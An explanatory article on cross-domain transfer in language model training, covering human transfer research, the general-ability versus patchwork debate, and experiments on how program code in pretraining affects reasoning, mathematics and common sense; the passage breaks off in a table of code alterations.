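# Transfer of skills across domains in language model training

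## What does it mean for a skill to transfer, and how is transfer measured?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It gets its abilities from training on a mixture of web pages, books, program code, mathematics and text in many human languages. Training on one part of the mixture can change how well the model handles something else, and researchers call this change transfer. For instance, a model trained on a lot of code may be better at arithmetic than one trained only on English. The term comes from psychology, where experimenters have asked for more than a century whether practice at one thing makes a person better at another. Measurements of transfer bear on an old dispute about whether ability is one general thing or many separate ones.

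### From raw text to a finished model

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network receives text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Training on billions of tokens produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

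Developers then usually train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they supply example questions with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the kinds of answers with higher rewards more likely. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) used both stages to teach a small existing model, Qwen3-4B, to disprove false mathematical statements. For SFT, the model received 1,000 false statements, each with a counterexample to imitate. For RL, it received 3,506 more and had to find its own counterexamples. A short Python program for each statement tested whether the proposed counterexample worked, and the result determined the reward.

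A domain is a body of training material or tasks that researchers treat as one kind, such as code, physics or text in Persian. Researchers choose where to draw the boundaries, so one may count all programming languages as a single domain while another separates Python from Java.

Transfer is a change in performance in one domain caused by training in another. It is positive if performance rises and negative if it falls. Zouak and colleagues found a severe negative case after SFT on examples that contained only false statements. The share of true theorems the model recognised, when given them in the same style of prompt, fell from 27% before SFT to zero afterwards. Researchers also use the term forgetting when further training destroys an ability that a model already had.

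### What practice does for people

The psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) ran the classic experiments on human transfer, reported in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. They tested people on one task, trained them on another until they had clearly improved, and then repeated the original test. In one experiment, people practised marking every word containing both *e* and *s* on a printed page, and the test was marking other things. In another, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They got better at rectangles, but nearly all of them improved less at judging areas of a different shape.

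Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task improves performance on another only to the extent that the two tasks share elements, a view now known as the theory of identical elements. For example, someone who has practised estimating the areas of rectangles may remember what 49 square centimetres looks like and compare a triangle with that memory. They might also have noticed that they always guess low, and so add a little to every guess, whatever the shape. Both habits carry over because they are useful in both tasks. On this account, practice does not strengthen a general ability to judge size.

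Later psychologists distinguished near transfer from far transfer. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) define near transfer as the spread of skills between closely related domains, as when a driver switches to another model of car. Far transfer occurs between domains that are only loosely related, such as mathematics and Latin. If Thorndike and Woodworth were right, near transfer should be common and far transfer rare.

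Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher on tests of cognitive ability than people who do not play (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread). This gap does not establish transfer, because clever people may be more likely to take up chess. Sala and Gobet therefore pooled experiments that compared children who were given lessons with a control group. Chess instruction raised scores on cognitive and school tests by 0.34 standard deviations. Music instruction raised them by 0.16, and exercises in working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, raised them by 0.12. A gain of 0.34 would move a child from the middle of the group past roughly 13 of every 100 classmates.

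Most of the apparent far transfer disappeared under better controls. Some studies used a passive control group, which got no special activity, and others used an active one, which did something else new and engaging. Music training had an effect of 0.25 standard deviations against passive groups and 0.03 against active ones. For working-memory training, the effects were 0.18 and 0.05. Only one chess study had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10. Much of the apparent far transfer therefore probably came from novelty and the expectation of improvement. Near transfer persisted with active controls. Working-memory training raised scores on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations against active groups, almost the same as against passive ones.

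In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) pooled meta-analyses covering nearly 22,000 participants, from children to older adults. When they counted only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for publication bias (positive results are published more often than null ones), near transfer from working-memory training shrank to about 0.19 standard deviations and far transfer to zero.

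*Near and far transfer: Is music special?* reanalyzes a data set that Sala and Gobet published in 2020 and finds a significant positive effect of music training where they had reported none. The objection is that they left out near-transfer results for the music groups but kept them for the active control groups. Whether a study finds far transfer can therefore depend on which tests the researcher counts as far. The problem is worse in studies of language models, because there is no agreed measure of the distance between domains such as Python and contract law.

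The null result in humans is a poor basis for predicting transfer in language models. A child who takes up chess has already had years of learning, and a few months of lessons add little to that. Pretraining starts from random weights, so any one domain can shape far more of the network's abilities. The vocabulary of the human research and its lesson about control groups still apply to language models.

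### General ability or a patchwork of skills

According to the general-ability hypothesis, training in any demanding domain builds mechanisms that all demanding tasks use, perhaps for following a long chain of steps or keeping track of which quantity is which. At the opposite extreme, according to the patchwork hypothesis, a model is a large collection of separate skills, each tied to the material it was learned from, and transfer happens only when two tasks use the same skill. The patchwork hypothesis is, in effect, Thorndike and Woodworth's theory applied to neural networks.

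Suppose developers add a large amount of mathematics to a model's training data without removing anything. If the model's ability is general, its scores should rise in physics, and also in legal reasoning and trip planning, which don't use algebra. If its ability is a collection of separate skills, its scores should rise on physics problems that need algebra but not on legal reasoning or trip planning.

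Suppose developers remove all program code from a model's training data. If the model relies on a general ability, its scores should fall on nearly every task, including tasks that look nothing like programming. If it has a patchwork of separate skills, its scores should collapse on programming and a few related tasks but change little elsewhere. In that case, if other text replaces the code, scores on that text's subjects should even improve.

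Both hypotheses predict near transfer, so even a large near-transfer effect cannot show which is right. Far transfer is more informative. The answer may also lie between the two extremes, with a few broad components that many tasks share and many narrow ones. Other relevant evidence includes whether different skills occupy the same parts of a network, and whether models that do well on one test also do well on the rest, as people tend to.

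### Why forecasters care

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over a version of this question from 2008 onwards. They formally debated whether the first group to build a self-improving AI would quickly control a much larger share of its world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. But in *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary of the dispute, Hanson (2011) wrote that the crux was how many powerful insights into thinking in general, as opposed to thinking about particular topics, remain undiscovered. He expected few. He thought future machines would owe their breadth mainly to computing power and a vast stock of specific mental content, and that general improvements in design would add little. Yudkowsky expected general design to matter much more, and cited the common IQ factor in human abilities as part of his evidence. Hanson answered that such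 correlations could have other causes.

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2017 in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero had reached superhuman strength at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself, using a single neural network and no human games. It did not need the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence against Hanson, who had argued that the need for such knowledge would impede rapid gains across many domains at once.

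AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because it learned only Go. Its success suggests that one simple method can master a domain quickly, but it doesn't show that a skill learned in one domain carries over to another. A general method that must start afresh in each domain still needs practice material and a way to score performance in each one.

Whether ability is general or a patchwork of separate skills matters in practice because RL needs a reward, and rewards are easiest to compute when a program can check the answer. The Python checkers of Zouak and colleagues typically took 132 milliseconds per attempt. Programs can check much of mathematics and programming this way, but nobody can check a litigation strategy or a ten-year research plan in a fraction of a second. If ability is general, heavy training in the few easily checked domains should produce competence in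 the others too, and rising mathematics scores are an early sign of it. If it is a patchwork, each profession needs its own data and its own way of marking answers, and mathematics scores are a poor guide to ability in other fields.

### Two ways to run the experiment

Comparing existing models that trained on code with models that did not reveals little about transfer from code, as Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) explain in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* Many developers do not disclose their training data, and even an open pair such as Llama 2 and Code Llama makes a poor comparison. Code Llama is Llama 2 after extra training on code, so the two differ in their total amount of training as well as in their data, which is the same kind of confound as in the chess-player problem.

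Petty and colleagues therefore trained their own models from scratch, each with about 374 million weights, on mixtures of English web text and code. Let $m$ be the share of code in the mixture. Then the numbers of code and language tokens are

$$N_{\text{code}} = m\,N_{\text{total}} \quad \text{and} \quad N_{\text{lang}} = N_{\text{total}} - N_{\text{code}} = (1-m)\,N_{\text{total}}.$$

In the fixed-budget design, which they call "competitive", $N_{\text{total}}$ stays at 132 billion tokens, and every token of code pushes out a token of English. In the additive design $N_{\text{lang}}$ stays at 132 billion and the code comes on top, so that the total has to grow:

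$$N_{\text{total}} = N_{\text{lang}} \times \frac{1}{1-m}.$$

Take a mixture with 25% code. Under a fixed budget, the model reads 0.25 × 132 = 33 billion tokens of code and 99 billion of English. In the additive design the total is 132 ÷ 0.75 = 176 billion, which leaves 44 billion tokens of code on top of the full 132 billion of English. The same sums for other shares, in billions of tokens, are:

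| Share of code | Fixed budget: English + code | Additive: English + code | Additive total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 132 + 0 | 132 + 0 | 132 |
| 25% | 99 + 33 | 132 + 44 | 176 |
| 50% | 66 + 66 | 132 + 132 | 264 |
| 90% | 13.2 + 118.8 | 132 + 1,188 | 1,320 |

The bottom right-hand corner explains why Petty and colleagues took the fixed-budget design up to 90% code but stopped the additive one at 50%.

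A fixed compute budget suits a developer deciding whether to use limited compute on code or English. Since all models train for equally long, a higher score cannot come from longer training. But a lower score could come from the added code or the missing English, and this design cannot separate the two effects.

The additive design removes that ambiguity because every model is trained on the same amount of English, but it introduces another. Models generally improve with more training of any sort, so a gain after 44 billion extra tokens of code might have come from the extra training rather than from the code itself. Petty and colleagues addressed this by building language-only controls of equal total size, in this example 176 billion tokens of English. The control serves the same purpose as an active control group in the music studies. If the model with code outperforms it, code helped more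 than the same amount of additional English, which is strong evidence of transfer. If the model with code scores between the control and the original 132-billion-token model, code helped, but more English would have helped more. If it scores below the original model, code did harm even though the amount of English was unchanged.

Scores also vary by chance, so Petty and colleagues trained five models on each data mixture, each from a different random starting point. For each task, they fitted a straight line to the scores against the share of code and used its slope to estimate transfer. They then shuffled the code shares among the scores and refitted the lines to see what slopes chance alone would produce. However, a straight line obscures any benefit that rises up to a certain share of code and then declines.

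Neither formula applies when researchers start from an existing model, as Zouak and colleagues did. They instead use the 1901 method of testing, training in one domain, and testing again.

### Four confounds

Several things besides transfer can change a score in the same direction as transfer would. The most obvious is reduced training in other domains. With a fixed training budget, a model trained on 90% code gets 13.2 billion tokens of English, a tenth of what a model trained without code gets. If it then fails a general-knowledge quiz, the lack of English could explain the failure without any interference from code. Petty and colleagues point out that such a model may do badly even at tasks related to code, because it was trained on too little English to understand the instructions.

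Domains also overlap. Code contains English because programmers write comments, often a line above a function that describes what it does. Petty and colleagues left the comments in, and they suspect that this pairing of English descriptions with precise procedures may be an important part of what helps on tasks outside programming. Because of the comments, the additive design holds English only approximately constant, since each extra billion tokens of code brings some English with it. Web text also contains stray pieces of code that cleaning missed.

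A third confound is answer format. Automatic graders mark a correct solution wrong if its final answer is not in a set place. After SFT on counterexamples, the model of Zouak and colleagues went from 13% to 55% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The original model had scored so low largely because it did not follow the answer template, which SFT taught it to do. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, the original model already formatted its answers properly, and SFT moved the score from 83% to 82%. Only the RL stage raised it, to 88%. The difference between the two tests is a good reason to distrust any transfer result that rests on a single benchmark.

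Researchers can sometimes test directly whether a gain comes from a superficial similarity between domains. In one task, Petty and colleagues had models translate English sentences into logical formulas full of brackets. Training on code might help there merely by teaching a model to close its brackets, so they counted how many outputs had balanced brackets. More code barely changed that count, so the gain in accuracy must have come from something else.

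The hardest confound to exclude is material that the model had already seen. Zouak and colleagues report that their own training data contained no problems from the public tests they used, but this doesn't cover Qwen3-4B's earlier training. That training may have included the test questions, in which case part of the score reflects memorization, or it may have already taught the skill. For example, a model pretrained on many physics textbooks might score higher on physics after RL on mathematics. The mathematics may have taught it something that physics needs, or it may have only taught it to write out its steps before answering, which let it use physics it already knew. Developers would welcome either improvement, but only the first kind could be expected in a field that the pretraining data had left out.

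## Does training on program code improve reasoning outside programming?

Many developers include program code in pretraining even for models not intended for programming. Code made up 4.5% of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3, according to *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025). Practitioners widely believe that code improves a model's general performance. As early as December 2022, Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot conjectured that training on code at least partly explained why OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was more capable than the earlier GPT-3 models. According to Petty and colleagues, the three researchers credited code with better "complex reasoning", a better grasp of connections between distant parts of a text, and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

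The idea is plausible. If a program defines a variable called `total` in line 3 and uses it again in line 90, a model must keep track of what `total` stands for to predict line 90 well. Programs also combine a small set of functions and variables in many ways. But the idea rested on a comparison of finished commercial models, and other such comparisons gave conflicting results. In comparisons that Petty and colleagues review, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that code-trained models were better at tracking entities through a text, while Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) found no benefit on tasks borrowed from cognitive psychology.

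### An early experiment with too little control

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, tested the idea by training a model of their own. They started from two existing Chinese models called PanGu, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion weights, which had learned from text alone. They then trained a third model, CodePanGu, from scratch on similar text plus about 50 gigabytes of Python. It had 2.6 billion weights. These are the percentages of correct answers after pretraining:

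| Test | Text only, 2.6B | Text only, 13B | Text and code, 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Chinese judicial examination | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| School science | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Judging whether code answers a question | 47.0 | 46.9 | 50.5 |

CodePanGu beat the text-only model of its own size on all five tests, and it beat the model with five times as many weights on four of them. Ma and colleagues concluded that code in pretraining improves general reasoning with almost no negative transfer.

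The margins are small, though. All three logic scores are multiples of 1/22, so the test probably had 22 questions, and CodePanGu got one more right than the smaller PanGu. The science gain is 0.13 percentage points. In the last test, the model had to label code as correct or wrong, and random guessing would score about 50%.

Petty and colleagues raise the more basic objection that CodePanGu had more training. It was trained on about 42 billion tokens, nearly 60% more than the roughly 26.5 billion used for the PanGu models. The models also differed in their optimizer settings and their number of attention heads (the components that pass information between positions in a text). In effect, Ma and colleagues ran an additive design without a language-only control, so gains this small could come from longer training of any kind.

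A second experiment by Ma and colleagues gave less encouraging results. They fine-tuned the smaller PanGu model on instructions, once with code included and once without. Including code raised its score on the judicial examination from 25.2% to 26.1% but lowered its score on analogies from 30.5% to 28.7%. Both versions started from the same pretrained network, so this comparison leaves fewer alternative explanations than the first. It shows no general gain in reasoning, since only the scores on the two programming tests improved clearly.

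### Code under a fixed budget

Aryabumi and colleagues controlled for the amount of training. They pretrained 64 models with either 470 million or 2.8 billion weights. In one experiment, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% of the data. The tests included eleven benchmarks of reasoning in ordinary language, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and two sets of factual questions.

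The model trained on 25% code did best on reasoning, scoring 3.4% higher than the model trained without code, but it scored 3.4% lower on factual questions. As the share of code rose to 75%, reasoning held up, but the loss in factual knowledge grew to 31%. When the training data was all code, reasoning fell by 18.3% and factual knowledge by 86%. These are relative changes, so a gain of 3.4% would raise a score of 50 to 51.7.

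Some loss of knowledge is unsurprising, because code replaced some of the text from which the model learns facts. The gain in reasoning is more informative, because the model with 25% code scored slightly higher than the model with none despite training on 50 billion fewer tokens of text. However, Aryabumi and colleagues trained only one model for each share of code, so some or all of the 3.4% difference could be due to chance.

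The headline gains are larger, at 8.2% for reasoning and 4.2% for world knowledge, again in relative terms. They come from a different recipe, in which the model trained first on an even mixture of code and text, and then on another 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. Of the 400 billion tokens in total, about 30% were code, most of it in the first half. The baseline trained on 400 billion tokens of text. A model that kept the even mixture throughout gained only 3.2% on reasoning. Another model, which started on code alone before moving to text, gained 8.8% on reasoning, but the model that went from the even mixture to mostly text beat it by 21% on factual questions.

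Both the order of training and the share of code therefore seem to matter. The best recipe improved factual knowledge even though it used roughly 120 billion fewer text tokens than the baseline. Part of the gain may come from the schedule, because the baseline trained in one run and the other model in two stages. A text-only model that also trained in two stages would have been a closer control.

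Aryabumi and colleagues made a tighter comparison at the end of pretraining. They trained one model on 40 billion more tokens of high-quality data, with either 20% code or none. Reasoning performance rose by 3.6% with code and did not improve without it, while world knowledge performance rose by 10.1% with code and 3.1% without it. Both versions started from the same model and received the same amount of extra training, so neither factor explains the difference.

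The two-stage recipes also beat the constant even mixture in models with 2.8 billion parameters. According to VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks*, cost kept the researchers from testing much larger models, but they expected the findings to hold there too.

### Gains on some tasks, losses on others

An average over eleven benchmarks can hide gains on some tasks and losses on others. Petty and colleagues looked for such opposing changes in their small models, under both the fixed-budget and the additive design.

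Code helped most when the answer had a formal structure, as in translating sentences into logical formulas. For example, "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes a formula that marks who ate and what was eaten. The test sentences combined familiar pieces in new ways. A phrase like "on the mat" might describe the subject of a sentence when in training it only ever described the object. On the version of the task with simpler formulas, accuracy on these new structures rose with the share of code. The fitted line rises by 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code under a fixed budget, and by 16.5 in the additive design. The additive mixtures stop at 50% code, so the gain within their tested range was about 8 points. On a harder version of the task, accuracy on new structures stayed near zero regardless of the training data.

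In the additive design, the models with code also beat the language-only controls of equal total size on these new structures. This is the cleanest evidence of positive transfer in these experiments, because neither missing English nor additional training can explain it.

Training on code also improved arithmetic. The models had to pick the product of two numbers from a list, and code helped more when the numbers had more digits. Under a fixed budget, accuracy peaked at 40 to 50% code and then declined. In the additive design, accuracy rose modestly.

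Performance on other tasks fell as the share of code grew. These tasks included rewriting active English sentences in the passive, answering general knowledge questions (such as how many legs a horse has), identifying the meaning that several words share, and interpreting implied answers. In one implied-answer question, a man who is asked whether he is afraid says that sharks never attack anybody, and the model must recognise this as a no. Scores on these tasks also fell in the additive design, where the amount of English stayed constant, so some of the decline must come from the code itself rather than the loss of English.

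Petty and colleagues also used BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, leaving out those about programming. For multiple-choice tasks under a fixed budget, the slopes of the fitted lines varied far more than those from shuffled data (p = 0.0002, meaning that chance would produce a difference this large about twice in 10,000 tries). The quarter of tasks that gained most also gained significantly more than chance would predict (p = 0.006). The average slope did not differ significantly from that of the shuffled data.

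Petty and colleagues conclude that code is on balance helpful, which is a somewhat stronger claim than this test supports. If code trained a general ability to reason, the average should have risen. Instead, the average stayed the same while the gains and losses spread more widely around it, which is closer to what the patchwork hypothesis predicts, at least for models this small.

### The case against standalone code

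In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), Zhao, Fang and colleagues argue that earlier studies wrongly attributed improvements in reasoning to code. Much of what those studies counted as code came with explanations in ordinary language, and perhaps these explanations, not the programs, improved reasoning. For example, Aryabumi and colleagues used some data in markup languages such as Markdown and HTML, which contain a lot of ordinary web text.

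To test this, Zhao and colleagues assembled a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and divided it into seven domains: web pages, code, code mixed with natural language, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. The code domain contained standalone programs, mostly from GitHub, without comments or explanation. Material that alternates between code and prose, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages, went into the mixed domain.

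They then trained one model on the full mixture, one without standalone code and one without mathematics. They kept the total amount of training constant by expanding the remaining domains in proportion. The mixed domain stayed in every version, so removing "code" removed only standalone programs. The models probably saw only a small part of the corpus. The published settings for one version of the model give 24,000 training steps of 2,048 sequences each, and those sequences would have to be about 200,000 tokens long to total 10 trillion tokens.

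The model trained without standalone code was much worse at programming but better at mathematics. Adding the code back lowered mathematics scores by 14.38% on average. It made almost no difference on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems (+0.4%), but scores on harder collections fell by 22.64% on MATH, 47.16% on OlympiadBench (competition problems) and 71.53% on Minerva-Math. Adding code also lowered scores on PIQA and HellaSwag, two tests of everyday common sense, by 2.11% and 2.39%.

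These percentages are almost certainly relative, though Zhao and colleagues do not say whether they are. A loss of 71.53 percentage points on Minerva-Math would require the model without code to score at least 71.53%, but the highest score on that test among the four other models for which they publish absolute scores is 18%. When scores are this low, a change of a few points is a large percentage change.

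Results from the four other models also cast doubt on the pattern. Two are mixture-of-experts models like the main one, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, or experts. They have 32 and 16 experts instead of 64. The other two are ordinary dense models with 5 billion and 1 billion weights. Each pair of numbers in the table below gives the score with standalone code, then the score without it. The averages are plain means of the paper's individual mathematics scores. I didn't use the paper's own totals because they look unreliable. Its programming totals for the 32-expert and 16-expert models are identical, although the individual scores differ.

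| Model | Average of mathematics tests | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 33.8 / 35.9 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 | 9.9 / 13.6 |
| 16 experts | 30.4 / 31.3 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 | 9.9 / 13.2 |
| Dense, 5B | 42.5 / 43.9 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 | 18.0 / 14.3 |
| Dense, 1B | 24.1 / 25.4 | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 | 7.4 / 7.0 |

The average is lower with code in all four models, as in the main result, but the losses are much smaller, at 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points, or 3 to 6% in relative terms, compared with 14.38% in the main result. Scores on OlympiadBench, where the main model lost almost half its score, rose with code in all four models. Zhao and colleagues describe these results as consistent with their main findings, but the claim that code does most harm on the hardest mathematics does not hold in these models.

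### Interference or lost mathematics?

Even the consistent part of the result has two possible explanations. Code may interfere with learning mathematics, or the model trained without code may be better at mathematics simply because it was trained on more of it.

If code makes up a share $m$ of the mixture and the other domains expand in proportion to replace it, each of them grows by a factor of

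$$\frac{1}{1-m}.$$

Zhao and colleagues note that code usually accounts for 10 to 30% of pretraining data. At 20%, removing it would give the model 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much mathematics and as much code mixed with explanation. At 30%, the factor would be 1.43. Removing the mathematics data altogether cut the 32-expert model's average on these tests from 33.8 to 17.9, so a quarter more of it could well raise the average by two points, the difference between that model's versions with and without code.

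Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that more code leaves less room for mathematics data, which lowers mathematical performance. Their experiment therefore supports only the claim that, in this mixture, a token of standalone code improves mathematical performance less than an average token of the other data. To measure whether code interferes with mathematics, they would have to hold the amount of mathematics data constant, either by replacing the code with web pages alone or by adding code without removing other data.

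Petty and colleagues used an additive design, and arithmetic improved modestly with code. The two results are compatible. Petty and colleagues mixed code with English web text, which presumably contains little mathematics, so code had little mathematics to displace even under a fixed budget. They also left the comments in the code. Their arithmetic task was to pick the product of two long numbers from a list, which is a different skill from solving a competition problem. Because the studies differ in all these ways, nobody can yet say which difference explains why code helped in one and hurt in the other.

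Removing mathematics from training also tested transfer in the other direction, but the scores were too low and too unstable to show that mathematics transfers to programming, for instance by teaching the kind of problem-solving that programming contests require. In the main model, including mathematics improved scores on CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, by 37.11%, and on LiveCodeBench by 11.26%, but lowered scores on CruxEval, which tests reasoning about code, by 17.30%. In the four other models, CruxEval scores were always higher with mathematics, and CodeForces scores rose in only one, from 3.9% to 5.6%. In the 5-billion-weight model, the CodeForces score fell from 5.9% to 1.2%.

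### Mathematics laid out like code

If bare programs do not help with mathematics, the visible structure that often accompanies them might. Zhao and colleagues suspected that it helps to train on text that breaks a problem into steps, with each step depending on the ones before. They call mathematical texts with this structure "cognitive scaffolds".

One example is the problem of finding every integer $n$ for which $n^2+n+1$ divides $n^5+n^2+1$. The solution calls the divisor $d$ and states under a separate heading that $n^3$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $d$. It uses this to replace $n^5$ with $n^2$, then carries the simpler expression into the next step. A solution in continuous prose might contain the same algebra but leave the reader to work out where each step begins and ends.

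To find such texts in bulk, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish 200,000 samples of code from 200,000 samples of other text. They ran it on their mathematics data and kept the texts it classified as code-like. They then replaced part of the ordinary mathematics with these texts, keeping the total amount of mathematics the same.

Mathematics scores rose by 17.56% on average, again apparently in relative terms. The gains were 23.17% on MATH and 47.78% on OlympiadBench, while programming scores fell by only about 1%. Scores on easier problems also fell, by 6.29% on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues suggest that explicit structure hinders a model on problems it could have solved directly in ordinary language.

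This result avoids the budget problem, since one kind of mathematics replaced another. But the selected texts differ in more than layout. They are over five times as long as those in the MATH corpus, use more symbols, and contain 4.4 derivation steps on average, compared with 3.4. Long, fully worked solutions might help a model however they are laid out. A control group of equally long and detailed texts without the code-like format would show whether the layout itself helps. Either way, the experiment shows that better mathematics data improves performance in mathematics, which is near transfer at most. Zhao and colleagues propose that the same structure could help with planning experiments or reasoning about causes, but they report gains only in mathematics.

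To look for signs of competition between domains inside the models, Zhao and colleagues also recorded how often the router chose each of the 64 experts on each type of test. They compared these frequencies between models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Removing code from the training data substantially changed which experts handled programming questions, and also changed the routing of mathematics questions. Removing the scaffolds had smaller effects, spread thinly over many experts. They read this as evidence that scaffolds improve reasoning without disturbing the division of labour between experts.

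One weakness of this comparison is that experts acquire their roles during training, so expert number 12 may have entirely different functions in two models trained separately from different random weights. A fair baseline would be the divergence between two models trained on the same data from different starting points. Without it, a large divergence is hard to interpret. Even a reliable difference in routing would show only that the models process mathematics differently, which could be due to interference or simply to a change in the amount of mathematics.

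### Physical and social common sense

The small losses on PIQA and HellaSwag may mean that training on code reduces a model's knowledge of everyday life. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, report a similar loss and some apparent gains. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion weights on nine mixtures containing 25, 35 or 45% code, and calculated how closely scores on each test correlated with the share of code.

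HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, had a strong negative correlation with code. For the larger model, the paper reports this correlation as −0.94 in one place and −0.80 in another. PIQA, which tests knowledge of how physical objects behave, had a correlation of −0.77. Tests of social reasoning and general common sense had positive correlations of 0.51 for SIQA, 0.35 for BoolQ and 0.24 for CommonsenseQA. Fan and colleagues suggest that code contains few descriptions of the physical world but may help with more abstract reasoning.

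These correlations are calculated from nine mixtures for each model size, so a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlations for the two physical tests are that strong, but none of the three positive correlations is. With twenty benchmarks and two model sizes, a few moderate correlations would turn up by chance.

There is also a problem that more mixtures of the same kind would not solve. Whenever Fan and colleagues raised the share of code by 10 points, they lowered the share of web pages by 20 and raised the share of curated sources, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, by 10:

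| Code | Web pages | Curated sources |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65% | 10% |
| 35% | 45% | 20% |
| 45% | 25% | 30% |

The three shares are perfectly correlated, so any correlation with code is also a correlation with the loss of web pages. HellaSwag scores may have fallen because the model saw more code, or because it saw less than half as much text describing everyday scenes. Every mixture also contained at least 25% code, so the study cannot show the effect of the first 25%.

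### What the experiments support

Training on code improves performance on some tasks outside programming, but the 2022 conjecture was too broad. For translating sentences into formulas, code helps more than an equal amount of extra English. The gains vary by task, and scores on some tests of language and factual knowledge fall even when the amount of English stays the same. These results look more like changes in particular skills, with some interference between them, than a general improvement in reasoning.

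The studies probably disagree largely because code replaced different data in each. Aryabumi and colleagues added code to a mixture that was otherwise all text, much of it web pages, and a moderate amount supplied patterns that were scarce in that text. Zhao and colleagues added programs without explanations to a mixture that already contained mathematics and explained code, so the programs displaced data that was more useful for the mathematics tests. If so, code helps reasoning less as the rest of the data supplies more of the same patterns.

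None of these studies tested the explanation directly. A direct test would train a model of several billion weights on fixed amounts of text and mathematics plus added code, and compare it with a control that received the same quantity of extra text instead of code. For now, the evidence that code itself improves reasoning comes mainly from models with fewer than 3 billion weights, and the evidence that it harms mathematics comes from an experiment that also changed the amount of mathematics.

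## Which properties of code help, and with what?

Changing the amount of code in the training data can show whether code helps or harms, but not why. A program differs from ordinary English in several ways at once. Its logic has to be consistent or it won't work. It sets out a procedure in order and marks every loop and branch. It is also cleaner than most web text, with a small set of keywords and a regular layout. So a model might learn logic from code, or a habit of working in explicit steps, or it might benefit simply because code is good, regular text to learn from.

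Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by altering the code in the training data. Most of them fine-tuned pretrained models, because pretraining a new model for each change would take far more compute. Those models could already program, so the experiments may show which data best brings out an existing skill rather than which data teaches a new one.

### Damaging code on purpose

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, collected programming exercises from six public data sets, then removed duplicates and any exercise tied to a particular programming language. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote solutions in ten languages, including Python, Java, C and Rust. This gave them 120,000 exercises with solutions, spread evenly over the languages. For comparison, they took 120,000 questions and answers in English from a general collection, excluding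 any about coding.

They then made thirteen altered copies of the code answers. Some alterations needed only a simple script, and GPT-4o-mini did the rest by rewriting each program. Suppose one of the answers was this Python function:

```python
# Count the warm days
def warm_days(temps):
    count = 0
    for t in temps:
        if t > 0:  # above freezing
            count += 1
    return count
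```

The table shows how each alteration would change part of the code. Waheed and colleagues classify each one as a change to the code's structure or to its meaning.

| Alteration | Class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all spaces and line breaks | Structure | `fortintemps:ift>0:count+=1` |
| Rewrite as pseudocode | Structure | `FOR EACH temperature, IF above 0 THEN add 1 to count` |
| Rewrite as a flowchart | Structure | `[Next temperature] → {Above 0?} → [Add 1 to count]` |
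| Rewrite as numbered steps in prose | Structure | 3. Check each temperature in turn. 4. If it is above zero, increase the count by one. |
| Translate into an imaginary language | Structure | `velk t om grathe: drin t > 0: plim += 1` |
| Replace names with placeholders | Meaning | `for var_3 in var_1: if var_3 > 0: var_2 += 1` |
| Replace keywords with nonsense | Meaning | `blorp t zint temps: wug t > 0: count += 1` |
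| Replace keywords with foreign words | Meaning | `maison t perro temps: brot t > 0: count += 1` |
| Remove comments | Meaning | Both comments disappear |
| Shuffle comments within the program | Meaning | `# above freezing` now stands at the top |
| Bring in comments from other programs | Meaning | `# Sort the names alphabetically` |
| Write better comments | Meaning | `# Return how many readings are above 0 °C` |
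| Write misleading comments | Meaning | `# TUNES THE PIANO, never run on Tuesdays` |

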